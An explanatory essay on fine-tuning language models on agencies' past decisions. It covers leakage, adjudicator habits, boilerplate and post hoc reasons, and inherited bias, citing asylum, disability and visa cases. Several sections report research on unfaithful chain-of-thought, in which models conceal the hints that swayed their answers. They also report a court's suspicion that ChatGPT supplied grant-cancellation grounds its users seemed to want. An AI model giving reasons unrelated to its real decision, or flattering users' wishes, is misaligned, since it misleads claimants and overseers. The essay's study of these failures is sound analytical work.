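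Leakage makes a model perform better in testing than it will in use. A new claim has no opening paragraph that announces the result and no stock phrase that depends on it, so a model that relied on them can use only whatever else it learned.

Even with the announcement removed, a summary still reflects the adjudicator's choice of facts. In Dana Holt's case, an adjudicator who had decided to refuse might write only that she applied nine months late, while one who had decided to pay might describe her father's illness and the care she gave him. A model trained on such summaries would learn that claims whose summaries mention a sick parent tend to succeed. It could then overestimate how often the office accepted that excuse, because the summaries of refused claims might leave out that the claimant had also nursed a parent.

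### Issues and cases that nobody decided

A refusal often decides fewer issues than it appears to. USCIS can waive the usual job-offer requirement for some skilled immigrants if their petitions pass three tests. The last is whether the waiver would, on balance, benefit the United States. If a petition fails an earlier test, the appeals office can dismiss the case and "reserve" the last one, meaning it doesn't rule on it.

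This is common. Afsharrad used language models to extract 45,290 findings on individual criteria from the office's decisions, with the following results.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Criterion met | 18.0% |
| Criterion not met | 56.2% |
| Reserved, because another issue settled the case | 19.8% |
| Waived, because the petitioner did not raise it on appeal | 3.4% |
| Not addressed | 2.6% |

Engineers who wanted a yes-or-no label might count everything except "met" as a failure. The failure rate would then be 82 percent, compared with about 76 percent among the findings the office made. The model would also learn that thousands of petitions had failed tests that nobody applied to them. Leaving out the undecided findings avoids these false labels but makes the sample less representative, because the office is more likely to reach the last test when a petition has passed the earlier ones.

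The category of a case can also be misleading. Of 7,699 decisions that USCIS had filed under the code for this waiver, only 68 percent analysed the waiver. The others dealt with matters such as procedure or the petitioner's basic qualifications. A model trained to predict "waiver refused" from that code would learn to treat several kinds of refusal as one.

Some cases end without a decision. Suppose 150 people make similar claims, and the agency settles the 50 strongest by agreeing to pay. Adjudicators decide the other 100 and deny 60. The denial rate in the written record is 60 percent, although only 40 percent of all the claimants were unsuccessful. Withdrawals can distort the record in either direction, since people may give up because their claims are weak or because they cannot afford to wait.

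Even a complete set of published decisions may be heavily one-sided. The USCIS appeals office dismissed or rejected about 84 percent of the cases in Afsharrad's dataset and sustained only 5.4 percent. A program that always answered "dismissed" would be right about 84 percent of the time, so a model's accuracy means little unless it is compared with that baseline.

### Learning the adjudicator

Files that look alike may also have different outcomes because different people decided them. Suppose two adjudicators each handled 50 of the 100 files. The first denied 45 and the second denied 15, for the same total of 60 denials. If the input names the adjudicator, a model using greedy decoding will deny every case assigned to the first and grant every case assigned to the second. If engineers remove the names, it will deny all 100, and its output will no longer reflect the second adjudicator's more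 generous approach.

Zambrano tested how much a model gains by learning from a single judge's rulings. The study used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where a child should live after the parents separate, a question on which the law gives judges wide discretion. A language model extracted facts that would have been available before the ruling, such as what each parent asked for, whether there was a history of abuse and how close the parents lived to the school. Zambrano then trained simpler predictive models on these facts. Thirteen "specialist" models each learned from one judge's rulings, and a "generalist" learned from 11,975 rulings by many other judges.

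When both models were tested on the same judge, the specialist beat the generalist for all 13 judges with one algorithm, a random forest, and for nine of the 13 with each of two other algorithms. The best specialist had an F1 score of 92.85, and the best generalist had 82.63. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a model misses an outcome or wrongly predicts it. These two scores are a poor comparison because they come from different algorithms and different test cases, and the specialist's test set contained only 63 rulings.

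The gap varied widely between judges. For the judge whom Zambrano calls Faubers, the random forest specialist scored 83.1 and the generalist 68.6, while for another judge they were almost level. The test sets were small, at 62 to 165 rulings. Many cases also involved siblings, each with a separate ruling. If siblings were split between the training and test data, the specialist would have had an advantage unrelated to the judge's habits.

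The specialist models may have learned some habits of the court rather than of the judge. Two of the judges, Dacrons and Echevin, sat at Caen. The random forest trained on Dacrons's rulings scored 86.6 on Echevin's rulings, where Echevin's own model scored 87.0. Echevin's model did slightly better on Dacrons's rulings than Dacrons's own model did. Other models transferred much less well, which supports the idea that decision-makers differ in stable ways, but the experiment doesn't cleanly separate a person's habits from local practice.

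The models also relied heavily on legally relevant facts. The parents' requests and the child's wishes mattered most, and French judges may rule only on what the parties request. When Zambrano removed evidence about parental behaviour, including abuse, overall accuracy hardly changed. Judges may still have considered abuse, because the data recorded abuse by the father in only about 7 percent of rulings, and a fact can decide a few cases while barely changing average accuracy. An agency that judged its model by average accuracy could miss a failure on those cases.

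Zambrano also cites Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta's *When Fairness Isn’t Statistical* (2025) as evidence that models learn judges' habits more than legal substance, but its findings support a weaker conclusion. The study covers 59,112 decisions by Canada's refugee tribunals between 1996 and 2022, of which 72.9 percent were rejections. The researchers trained a random forest on facts extracted from the decisions and measured how much each type of fact contributed to its predictions.

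Contextual facts, such as the adjudicator, the city and the dates, made up 37 percent of the total contribution. Facts central to the legal reasoning, such as the claimant's credibility and the ground for asylum, made up 15 percent. This is the best evidence for the claim that the model had learned something other than the law. But the date of the hearing was the most influential single fact, ahead of the adjudicator. The share of claims granted rose from 2.5 percent in 2000 to 40.1 percent in 2012, and a date can stand in for changes in the law or in the countries people were fleeing. The method of measuring contributions also tends to favour facts with many possible values, such as dates.

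A model given only the adjudicator's identity was right 73.2 percent of the time, barely better than predicting rejection in every case. Barale and colleagues write that identity "does not strongly predict outcomes" in their models. But a model given only the legal explanations did just slightly better, at 74.1 percent, and one given all the extracted facts reached 79.1 percent. None of these models predicted asylum decisions very well.

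Zambrano's reading rests largely on a further test with six adjudicators, three who had rejected every claim and three who had granted an unusually large share. On their 592 decisions, the full model's F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8, which Zambrano takes as proof that it had learned their habits, but its accuracy fell from 79.1 to 77.0 percent. Using identity alone, the model was 70.0 percent accurate, while predicting rejection every time would have been right about 72 percent of the time. These results are weak support for the claim, particularly because the researchers had picked adjudicators from the two extremes.

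A neural network trained on the full text of the decisions was much more accurate, at 94.9 percent. But the full text includes everything from the initial arguments to the final judgment, so leakage could easily explain the difference.

The differences between adjudicators are nevertheless real. Among the Canadian adjudicators, the share of claims granted ranged from 0 to 100 percent, though some of that spread may arise because adjudicators specialise in particular countries or types of claim. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) addresses this problem for US immigration courts by comparing the judge assigned to each case with the alternates at the same court, using a model to estimate how likely each would have been to grant asylum. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (2023) tried to predict decisions from scores for partisanship and consistency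 alone, to estimate how much such factors influenced the results.

Models fitted to one judge also transferred unevenly to another in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026). Many models fitted the first judge's decisions about equally well, but when the researchers applied them to another judge, some still worked and others were wrong more than half the time. A good fit to one adjudicator's past decisions therefore doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for another.

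Deleting adjudicators' names would not necessarily remove their influence, because the city, date and writing can still narrow down who decided a case. When Barale and colleagues sorted the six adjudicators' decisions into two groups by similarity of wording, 98 percent of one group came from the three who granted most often, and 86 percent of the other came from the three who never granted. The wording may partly reflect the outcomes rather than the adjudicators, but a language model trained on the text could learn the pattern either way. Differences between adjudicators can also affect some groups of claimants more than others, as a later section explains.

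### Two million warranty claims

These studies mostly used older predictive methods, and their datasets were small by commercial standards. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on a large set of past claims and measured the results, although the claims concerned car repairs. They had about 2 million warranty records, each containing a customer's complaint, a technician's diagnosis and the repair the technician recorded. They used LoRA to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model, to write the repair from the complaint and diagnosis.

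To test the model, people compared its answers with the recorded repairs in 200 cases and scored each from 0 to 1. An answer counted as accurate if it scored at least 0.8, which meant it covered the recorded repair with at most minor omissions. The fine-tuned model was accurate in 81.5 percent of cases, compared with 56 to 64 percent for three setups without fine-tuning.

The comparison favored the untuned setups somewhat, because the researchers scored only their usable answers. The original DeepSeek model gave a usable answer in 8 percent of cases (16 out of 200), so its accuracy of 56 percent is a very rough estimate. A second open model, Qwen, gave usable answers 97.5 percent of the time when the prompt specified the format, and 62 percent of those were accurate. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model which repairs these technicians tended to record, as well as how to format an answer.

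The test cannot show whether the repair was necessary, whether it fixed the car or whether the warranty covered it. If technicians routinely replaced a part that they could have cleaned, the test would count a model as accurate for recommending replacement and wrong for recommending cleaning. A test against past outcomes has the same flaw in Holt's case, where it would count the $0 answer as correct.

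Errors in the records also affected the score. Some repair fields contained billing notes or comments from claims staff instead of a repair, even after the researchers tried to clean the data. Accuracy rose to 92.0 percent on a subset of cases with clear, consistent records. Part of that increase probably came from removing cases in which the model was right and the record was poor, but clear records may also describe simpler repairs. In a separate check, another language model gave low scores to 81 of 1,500 answers, but people who inspected those 81 found that many differed from the record only in wording or level of detail.

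Cleaning the text this way makes the record a more accurate account of what the technicians did. To find out whether they made the right repair, someone would have to inspect the cars, or at least check which ones came back. An agency could similarly have someone decide a sample of old cases again under the statute, without seeing the original outcomes, and then compare the model's answers with the new decisions. Reversals on appeal correct some errors, but only for the people who appealed.

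## Boilerplate reasons and learned post hoc justification

Adjudicators rarely write their reasons from scratch. An official with a heavy caseload often starts from standard sentences supplied by headquarters or a software tool, picks the ones that suit the result and perhaps adds details from the file. Lawyers call these reused sentences boilerplate. Boilerplate saves time, but a sentence that fits every refusal doesn't explain why a particular case was refused. A model trained on such decisions may learn post hoc justification, which means composing a reason to support a decision already reached on other grounds.

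### The American disability template

Christine Bjornson had not worked since a car accident in 1999. According to Judge Posner's opinion in *Bjornson v. Astrue* (2012), she had apparently undergone nine brain and spinal operations, and she testified to excruciating headaches four or five days a week. To receive Social Security disability benefits, she had to show that she was already unable to work in June 2005, when her insurance coverage ended.

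A vocational expert told the administrative law judge deciding Bjornson's claim that she could work as a clerk in a real estate office. But the expert added that no job would be open to her if she had to lie down for an hour at unpredictable times during the working day. The case therefore depended largely on whether the judge believed her account of her headaches. He didn't believe it, and he denied the claim.

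His decision included a passage that the Social Security Administration had drafted for its judges to insert wherever it applied. In it, he accepted that Bjornson's condition could cause her symptoms but found her statements about their severity not credible "to the extent they are inconsistent with the above residual functional capacity assessment." Residual functional capacity is the agency's term for the work a person can still do.

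Writing for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, Posner objected that this "gets things backwards." The judge needed to decide whether to believe Bjornson before he could assess her ability to work. The template implied that he had settled her ability to work first and used it to judge her credibility. The assessment also wasn't "above", since it came later in the decision. The government defended the template as an indispensable aid to overworked judges, but its lawyer admitted, when the court asked, that he did not know what the passage meant.

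Some of the reasons the judge wrote specifically for Bjornson's case were no better. One doctor had found that she could sit, stand and walk for a total of three hours in an eight-hour day. The judge suggested that the doctor might have been helping a patient out of sympathy, but she was not his patient. A state agency had paid him to examine her once. The court sent the case back to the Social Security Administration.

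The agency kept using the template. In *Faust v. Colvin* (2014), Judge Crabb of the federal district court in western Wisconsin found nearly the same passage in another denial and called the agency's persistence "perplexing". But the passage alone did not justify overturning a decision if the agency's judge had given real grounds elsewhere. Crabb reversed the denial because the agency's judge had ignored almost all of the claimant's testimony, including her statement that she could not lift ten pounds. The template therefore appears in well-reasoned decisions and in decisions with hardly any reasoning, and a model trained on the archive would learn it from both.

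### Chinook and Canadian visa refusals

Canada's immigration department built Chinook on Excel in 2018 to handle a growing number of temporary visa applications. The program displays applicants' information to visa officers and, as Justice Battista explains in *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), offers them pre-generated reasons for refusal, which they can adapt to the case.

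Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business that stopped operating during the pandemic. She applied for a permit to study management in Canada and said the course would help her set up another such business. An officer using Chinook refused the application because he or she saw no "logical progression of studies and career" and doubted that Mehrara would go home. The officer also thought that bringing her son would weaken her ties to Iran, but did not explain why the fact that her husband was staying there was given so little weight.

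Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had not explain​ed why these doubts outweighed Mehrara's detailed evidence, but he found no proof that Chinook had caused the error. The department deletes the tool's output daily, so nobody could retrieve the officer's working notes. Battista warned that this might not be best practice, but held that the court did not need the notes, because an officer's thoughts are "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" when a court reviews the reasons. *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from Administrative Law Matters, concludes that applicants will learn little about such tools from court cases unless the reasons point to a problem.

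Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, find that across five Chinook cases the Federal Court consistently allows officers to use the tool and asks whether their reasons deal with the evidence. Two recent rulings, neither of which mentions Chinook, show that the court treats boilerplate in the same way.

In *Mirrajaby v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), a woman and her son applied to visit her husband, who was working in Canada, for two weeks. The officer refused both applications with identical notes. The officer wrote that the applicant's finances could not support the trip "for themselves (and any accompanying family member(s), if applicable)", without adapting the wording to the person. Justice Norris saw nothing wrong with templates as such. But the family had provided detailed financial information, and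 the officer did not explain why it was insufficient for such a brief visit, so Norris set both refusals aside.

The applicant in *Shaterhosseini v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026) wanted to visit his common-law spouse and their children in Vancouver. In notes that were again short and standard, the officer wrote that he had significant family ties in Canada and none outside it. The applicant had listed his parents and four siblings in Iran, but could point to no other evidence that the officer had overlooked. Justice Ngo upheld the refusal because the officer could reasonably doubt that the applicant would leave his immediate family.

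These cases differ in how well the notes fit the files, and a model trained on the notes alone could not learn that difference.

### Reasons that arrive too late

When an agency's reasons are weak, its lawyers may offer better ones in court. US courts generally refuse to consider them. Under the rule named after *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a 1943 Supreme Court case, a court judges a decision on the grounds the agency gave. In Bjornson's case, for example, the government argued that medical evidence from after June 2005 was irrelevant. But the administrative law judge had ruled that he could consider it, so Posner held that the argument violated the *Chenery* rule and was also wrong on the facts.

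Canadian courts have a similar rule. In *Ilyas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), an officer had refused a visa to a Pakistani businessman because his business purpose was "insufficiently substantiated". The government's lawyer suggested that the officer had wanted documents such as an itinerary. Justice Thorne agreed that this might have been a valid reason if the officer had given it, but declined to guess and set the refusal aside. Ilyas also claimed that Chinook had made the decision by itself, because three entries in his file had the same timestamp to the second. Thorne found no evidence for this claim.

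These rules exclude reasons that lawyers add after the decision, but not reasons stated in the decision that did not influence the outcome. A language model can produce a verdict and its reasons in one document, so the reasons would meet the timing requirement even if they had no influence on the verdict.

### How a model learns reasons from verdicts

The last section described how fine-tuning on past outcomes teaches a model to match them. Suppose the training text now contains a verdict y followed by a written reason r, with x again standing for the file. The loss for each case has two parts:

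L = −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y)

The first part measures how well the model predicts the verdict, and the second how well it predicts the reason once it has the file and the verdict. In Dana Holt's invented case, the office refused back payments with the sentence "The claimant has not shown good cause for the delay." Suppose adjudicators used this sentence in 90 percent of refusals, whatever the file contained, and never in an award. The reason then depends only on the verdict:

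p(r | x, y) = p(r | y)

The model's loss on the reason is lowest when it gives the stock sentence a probability of 0.9 after every refusal. Taking account of Holt's father would not lower the loss further, so the model learns to produce reasons from verdicts without connecting them to the facts.

Real archives only approximate this. An officer may choose between stock sentences about money and family ties partly on the basis of the file. Many decisions also add reasons specific to the case. In a 2014 passage quoted in an index of cases citing *Bjornson*, the Ninth Circuit observed that disability judges typically identify the testimony they did not believe after using the template. A model can predict such passages better if it uses the file. It also soon learns to predict boilerplate almost perfectly, and most of the remaining loss then comes from the text specific to each case. Boilerplate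 therefore need not prevent a model from learning to discuss facts.

But a reason can cite the facts and still be post hoc. An adjudicator who had already decided to refuse Holt's claim might write, "The claimant was in good health throughout the period." The sentence is true and comes from her file, but the adjudicator chose it to support the refusal. A model trained on many such sentences would learn to search a file for facts that favour a given verdict. Its reasons would be harder to recognise as post hoc than stock phrases.

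### Putting the reason before the verdict

Engineers might try to solve this by reversing the order. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) describes the usual method, in which each training example contains a reason followed by an answer. A language model writes from left to right, so its answer can then depend on the reason it has just written. The loss becomes:

L = −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

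With boilerplate, however, this changes little. The two orders are different ways of splitting the same probability:

p(y | x) p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) p(y | x, r)

Take a group of similar files of which the office refused 60 percent. If 90 percent of refusals contain the stock sentence, a model that has learned these frequencies will write it with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. Once it has done so, it will refuse with near certainty, because the sentence never appears in an award. Even if adjudicators had left the sentence in 1 percent of awards by mistake, the probability of refusal would be:

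0.54 / (0.54 + 0.4 × 0.01) ≈ 0.993

Once the model generates the stock sentence, the verdict is in effect decided. Whatever made refusal likely also made the sentence likely, so the reason appears before the verdict but did not produce it.

Writing the reason first can help if the reason contains actual steps of reasoning. For example, a decision might begin, "The claimant was nursing her dying father. The court has held that this is good cause." A model that writes these sentences is more likely to award the money. But it will learn to write such reasoning only if the training data contains it. Engineers could also leave the reasons out of the corpus, an option discussed in a later section.

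### Experiments with stated reasons

An adjudicator usually knows the outcome by the time the written reasons are finished. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They gave a large model questions with their answers and had it write reasoning leading from each question to its answer. They then trained smaller models on this reasoning and had them answer new questions without seeing the answers.

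After Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was trained on 100,000 such examples, its score fell from 70.0 to 33.3 on a mathematics competition and from 58.1 to 49.5 on a test of graduate-level science. The training questions included little difficult mathematics, which probably explains part of the fall. But when the researchers used reasoning that depended less on the known answer, the mathematics score was 44.2, so how the reasoning was written seems to have mattered too.

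Peng and colleagues also tried telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end. To measure the effect, they compared how uncertain the model was about each next word with and without access to the answer:

A = average of [H(next word without answer) − H(next word with answer)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and a higher A means that the known answer shaped the reasoning more. The instruction raised a rescaled version of A from 47.5 to 52.5, even though the reasoning repeated slightly fewer words from the answer. When the model first drafted an abstract outline of the steps, the score fell to 33.3. An agency that simply told a model to reason with an open mind might therefore get reasons that only looked more independent.

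Models can copy the manner of human explanations very closely. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) fine-tuned a model on people's decisions and explanations, then used another model to convert explanations into lists of numbers representing their meaning. For each scenario, the average human explanation and the average model explanation had a similarity of between 0.99 and 1, where 1 is the maximum. This comparison does not test whether the explanations were related to the model's choices.

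Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent across 12 open models. In an earlier study with the same kinds of hint, it was 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

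In a keyword search, Young found that the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5 percent of their working but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. A claimant would normally receive only the final answer. The exact rates are uncertain because three methods of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The best current models are also newer than any of these.

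*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 leading models without planted hints, which are artificial, and found signs of post hoc reasoning. The models often wrote arguments for an answer they were already biased towards. Differently worded questions may instead have led them to recall different facts, but the researchers considered this explanation less likely.

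*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model could not do the task without it, and that models often continue reasoning after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the influence of stated reasoning to task difficulty. If this holds for agency work, the reasons a model gives for routine refusals would be the least trustworthy, because it could predict the verdict without them.

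### Changing a decisive fact

An agency can test its model's explanations by changing one fact in a file and running the model again. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wanted to be helpful. After the researchers insert the word "secretly", its answer is that Jordan wanted to take credit. Since nothing else changed, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

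In Holt's case, testers could run the model on her file with and without the evidence that she was nursing her father. There are four possible results.

| Does the verdict change? | Does the reason mention her father? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reason disclosed a fact that mattered |
| Yes | No | The reason left out a fact that mattered |
| No | Yes | The reason discussed a fact that did not change the verdict |
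| No | No | The fact affected neither the verdict nor the reason |

Cheah and colleagues summarise many such tests as the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, I for whether the change influenced the decision and M for whether the explanation mentioned it:

faithfulness = Corr(I, M)

Suppose the verdict changes in 50 of 100 tests, and the model mentions the inserted fact in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. The score is then 0.6. A model that always or never mentions the fact scores zero.

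The two small models they tested started with faithfulness scores near zero. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to predict which insertions would change their decisions, with a correlation above 0.66, but they still failed to mention those insertions in their explanations. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward a model for mentioning insertions that had changed its decision and leaving out those that had not, which raised the faithfulness score to as much as 0.664. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, but much less to a different kind of insertion. Since training on past decisions is normally supervised, an agency should not expect it to produce faithful reasons by itself.

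A faithful model can still be wrong. If the model refuses Holt with the same stock sentence whether or not her father was ill, it counts as faithful, because the illness affected neither the verdict nor the reason. But under the court ruling in her case, she should have received the money because of his illness. The reward also penalises a model for discussing a fact that did not change the result, even though the law sometimes requires that discussion. In *Mirrajaby*, the officer could have lawfully refused the visas only by explaining what was wrong with the family's finances. An agency would also need to check that the verdict is correct and reward proper discussion of important facts.

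*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test that starts from the model's stated reason. If the model refuses Holt and gives her good health as the reason, testers change the file to say that she was ill. If it still refuses her, her health was probably not decisive. Boilerplate such as "has not shown good cause" is difficult to test this way because it doesn't name a fact that testers could change.

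### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In May 2026, a federal court examined a large set of reasons written by a language model. The case concerned the National Endowment for the Humanities, an American agency that funds research and cultural projects. In April 2025, the government had cancelled more than 1,400 of the agency's grants, worth over $100 million. According to Judge McMahon's ruling in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit in the president's office, controlled the process.

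The agency's own staff had already rated the grants for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, a DOGE staff member, then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as unconnected. He pasted in short descriptions of the grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes" or "No" and then explain briefly, all in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications.

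The model gave its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict unless the model had done some reasoning before its visible answer. Many explanations were very poor. One project studied how the plastics industry had persuaded cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", restated the description and added "#DEI". McMahon suspected that it had inferred from the repeated requests that the staff wanted grounds for cancellation, and had supplied them. This was a plausible guess, and running the same descriptions with a neutral question would have been one way to test it.

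The grant holders never received these explanations, only form letters stating that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that the agency was redirecting funds to the president's agenda. The government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed that anyone had used AI. The explanations came to light only after the court ordered the government to produce more, and it handed over about 3,700 further documents. In Canada, by contrast, daily deletion may leave nothing to produce.

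Government lawyers argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" (WTOP News, *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*, 2026). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) explains that the court treated the classifications as the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The court ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation letters but did not order it to pay the money immediately (The Spokesman-Review, *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*).

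The grant holders won because the cancellations violated the First Amendment and equal protection, and because DOGE had no authority to make them. The ruling therefore does not settle whether an agency with a lawful purpose and the authority to decide may rely on reasons written by a model. The case also involved ChatGPT, a general chatbot that nobody had trained on the agency's past decisions. But it suggests that an agency cannot avoid responsibility for a model's reasons by pointing out that a model wrote them.

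### Human reasons can be post hoc too

People also decide by instinct and look for reasons afterwards, and courts rarely try to find out whether an official did so. In *Best v. Berryhill* (2018), a disability claimant relied on *Bjornson* to argue that a judge had reasoned backwards because she stated what work he could do before discussing some of the evidence. The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument because the order of a written decision does not establish the order in which its author thought. If courts ask only whether an official's reasons fit the record, it may seem unfair to ask more of a model.

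However, having to write reasons can change an official's mind. Someone who intends to refuse Holt and cannot find a good reason may decide to pay her. Boilerplate weakens this check because a stock sentence is always available. A model also weakens it because it can easily produce a fluent argument for either result.

Lawyers can also question officials under oath. The humanities agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, conceded in testimony that some of ChatGPT's explanations did not make sense. Officials may misremember or lie, but lawyers can check their answers against their emails and notes. If someone asks a model why it refused a claim last month, it will write a new explanation, which may be no more faithful than the original.

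In one respect, a model is easier to examine than an official. Testers can run it on Holt's file hundreds of times, changing one fact each time, whereas an official would remember the file. If the agency keeps the exact model and its inputs, it could learn more about what led to a refusal than by questioning the person who signed it.

Because courts focus on whether reasons fit the record, a model's post hoc reasons could still be harder to challenge than an official's. A model could have cited the Mirrajaby family's savings and plausibly explained why they were too small. A court would have been more likely to uphold that refusal, even if the savings had played no part in it.

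## How bias in past decisions is inherited

A model trained on an agency's past decisions can treat one group of claimants worse than another even if nobody at the agency intends it. When similar cases end differently depending on who decides them, training on many adjudicators' decisions can average out the inconsistency. But it preserves systematic bias, in which adjudicators consistently treat one group worse.

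### What averaging removes

In an invented benefits office, four adjudicators receive claims at random, and all the claims are equally strong. They deny the following percentages.

| Adjudicator | Claimants born locally | Claimants born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | 15% | 30% |
| Baker | 35% | 50% |
| Chen | 55% | 70% |
| Diaz | 75% | 90% |
| Average | 45% | 60% |

A claimant's chances depend heavily on who gets the file. But all four adjudicators also deny people born abroad 15 points more often. The denial rate for any claimant is:

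d = m + aⱼ + b·g

Here m is the average rate for claimants born locally, 45 percent, and aⱼ is how much harsher or milder adjudicator j is than average. The variable g is 1 for a claimant born abroad and 0 for anyone else, and b is the extra 15 points. If a model's input does not identify the adjudicator, the model learns the average over all four. The aⱼ terms add up to zero, so they drop out of that average, but b remains because it is the same for every adjudicator.

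If the model draws its answers at random according to these probabilities, it denies 45 percent of local claimants and 60 percent of those born abroad. If it always gives the more likely answer, it grants every local claim and denies every claim from a person born abroad. Its decisions are then consistent, but the gap in denial rates between the groups has grown from 15 percentage points to 100.

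Averaging works this way only if claims reach adjudicators at random. Suppose each adjudicator denied both groups at the rate in the first column, but Adams and Baker handled all the local claimants while Chen and Diaz handled everyone born abroad. The record would then contain denial rates of 25 percent for local claimants and 65 percent for those born abroad. A model could learn this 40-point gap even though no adjudicator was biased.

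### Asylum decisions in the United States

Inconsistency in US immigration courts is well documented. *Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* cites the 2007 book *Refugee Roulette*, which found that women judges granted asylum 44 percent more often than men. In 2016, government auditors confirmed that results varied between judges even after accounting for the court and the type of case.

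The study covers nearly 6 million proceedings since 1980, of which judges granted 12.9 percent. The researchers treated cases as similar if they shared a nationality, a court and a five-year period. They scored each judge by how often other judges reached the same result in similar cases, and the average score was 0.79. They also gave each decision a "partisanship" score, which was the share of similar cases that ended the opposite way when another party held the presidency or the state leaned the other way.

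Together, the two scores explained 58.5 percent of the variation in decisions. The researchers concluded that outcomes depended mostly on politics and the judge, rather than on the merits of the claim. That conclusion is too strong, because they had no data on the merits and calculated the partisanship score from the decision it was supposed to explain. Suppose judges denied 90 percent of similar cases under the other party. A denial would then score 0.1 and a grant 0.9, even if politics had made no difference. The researchers acknowledge this leakage. When they used only each judge's average agreement with colleagues, their model was right 87.0 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it had predicted denial in every case.

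The design cannot detect bias against a nationality, because it compares applicants only with others from the same country. If every judge in a court unfairly refused people from one country, the judges would all score as highly consistent. The researchers point out that scores would be high in El Paso, Texas, where judges rarely grant asylum.

Some large gaps in the data could also mislead a model. Applicants with lawyers won asylum in 26.3 percent of proceedings, and those without in 2.7 percent. Lawyers may choose stronger cases, and applicants without lawyers were much more likely to be in detention, so the gap does not measure how much a lawyer helps. But a model trained on these outcomes would learn that people without lawyers usually lose, and could count the lack of a lawyer against someone with a strong claim.

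### Why deleting the protected field is not enough

Deleting protected traits, such as ethnic origin or religion, from an agency's training data may not prevent bias, because other facts can act as proxies for them. McEvenue and Mann (2021) point out in *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making* that an address can stand in for national origin or religion. McEvenue was a policy director at Canada's immigration department, and Mann was a government lawyer.

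Suppose an office receives equal numbers of claims from two districts, North and South. In North, 80 percent of claimants were born abroad, and in South, 20 percent were. The claims are equally strong, but adjudicators deny 60 percent of claimants born abroad and 40 percent of the rest. The denial rate is therefore 56 percent in North and 44 percent in South. Engineers delete the birthplace field and train a model on the district alone.

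| Who decides | Denied, born abroad | Denied, born locally | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past adjudicators | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Model that samples its answers | 53.6% | 46.4% | 7.2 points |
| Model that gives the likelier answer | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Deleting the birthplace field narrows the gap if the model samples its answers. If the model always gives the more likely answer, it denies everyone in North, and the gap becomes three times as wide as before. Real files also contain names, languages, schools and employers. A language model can combine these to infer birthplace more accurately than it could from the district alone, which would bring the sampling model's gap closer to the original 20 points.

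Deletion causes other problems. The agency needs claimants' birthplaces to calculate a table like this one, so it should keep them for testing even if the model never receives them. The law also sometimes makes a protected trait relevant. McEvenue and Mann give the example of age, which is one of the criteria for economic immigration to Canada.

More elaborate corrections can fail too. In *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) used public data to predict crime rates in the wards of Bristol, England. Their models made larger errors in wards with more residents from ethnic minorities. The researchers tried four standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, and counted a remedy as effective if it improved fairness by more than 25 percent. When they trained on data from 2016 to 2021 and tested on 2022, only three combinations of remedy, model and group met this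 threshold. One likely reason was that the data changed over time. The study concerns neighbourhoods rather than individual claims, but an agency's model would also have to work on cases from after its training period.

### Biased wording

One official may write that a claimant "is not working", while another describes the same facts as "makes no effort to work". If adjudicators usually refuse people whose files contain the second phrase, a model trained on their decisions will associate it with refusal. If officials use that phrase more often for one group, the model will refuse that group more often.

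Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The "10th Juror"*, tested ways to find biased language in 3,747 sentences from Dutch government documents. Experts had labelled each sentence as biased or not, using nine categories that included migration, disability and welfare. The bias usually came from polite sentences implying that a group was suspicious, incompetent or a burden, and was rarely as obvious as a slur.

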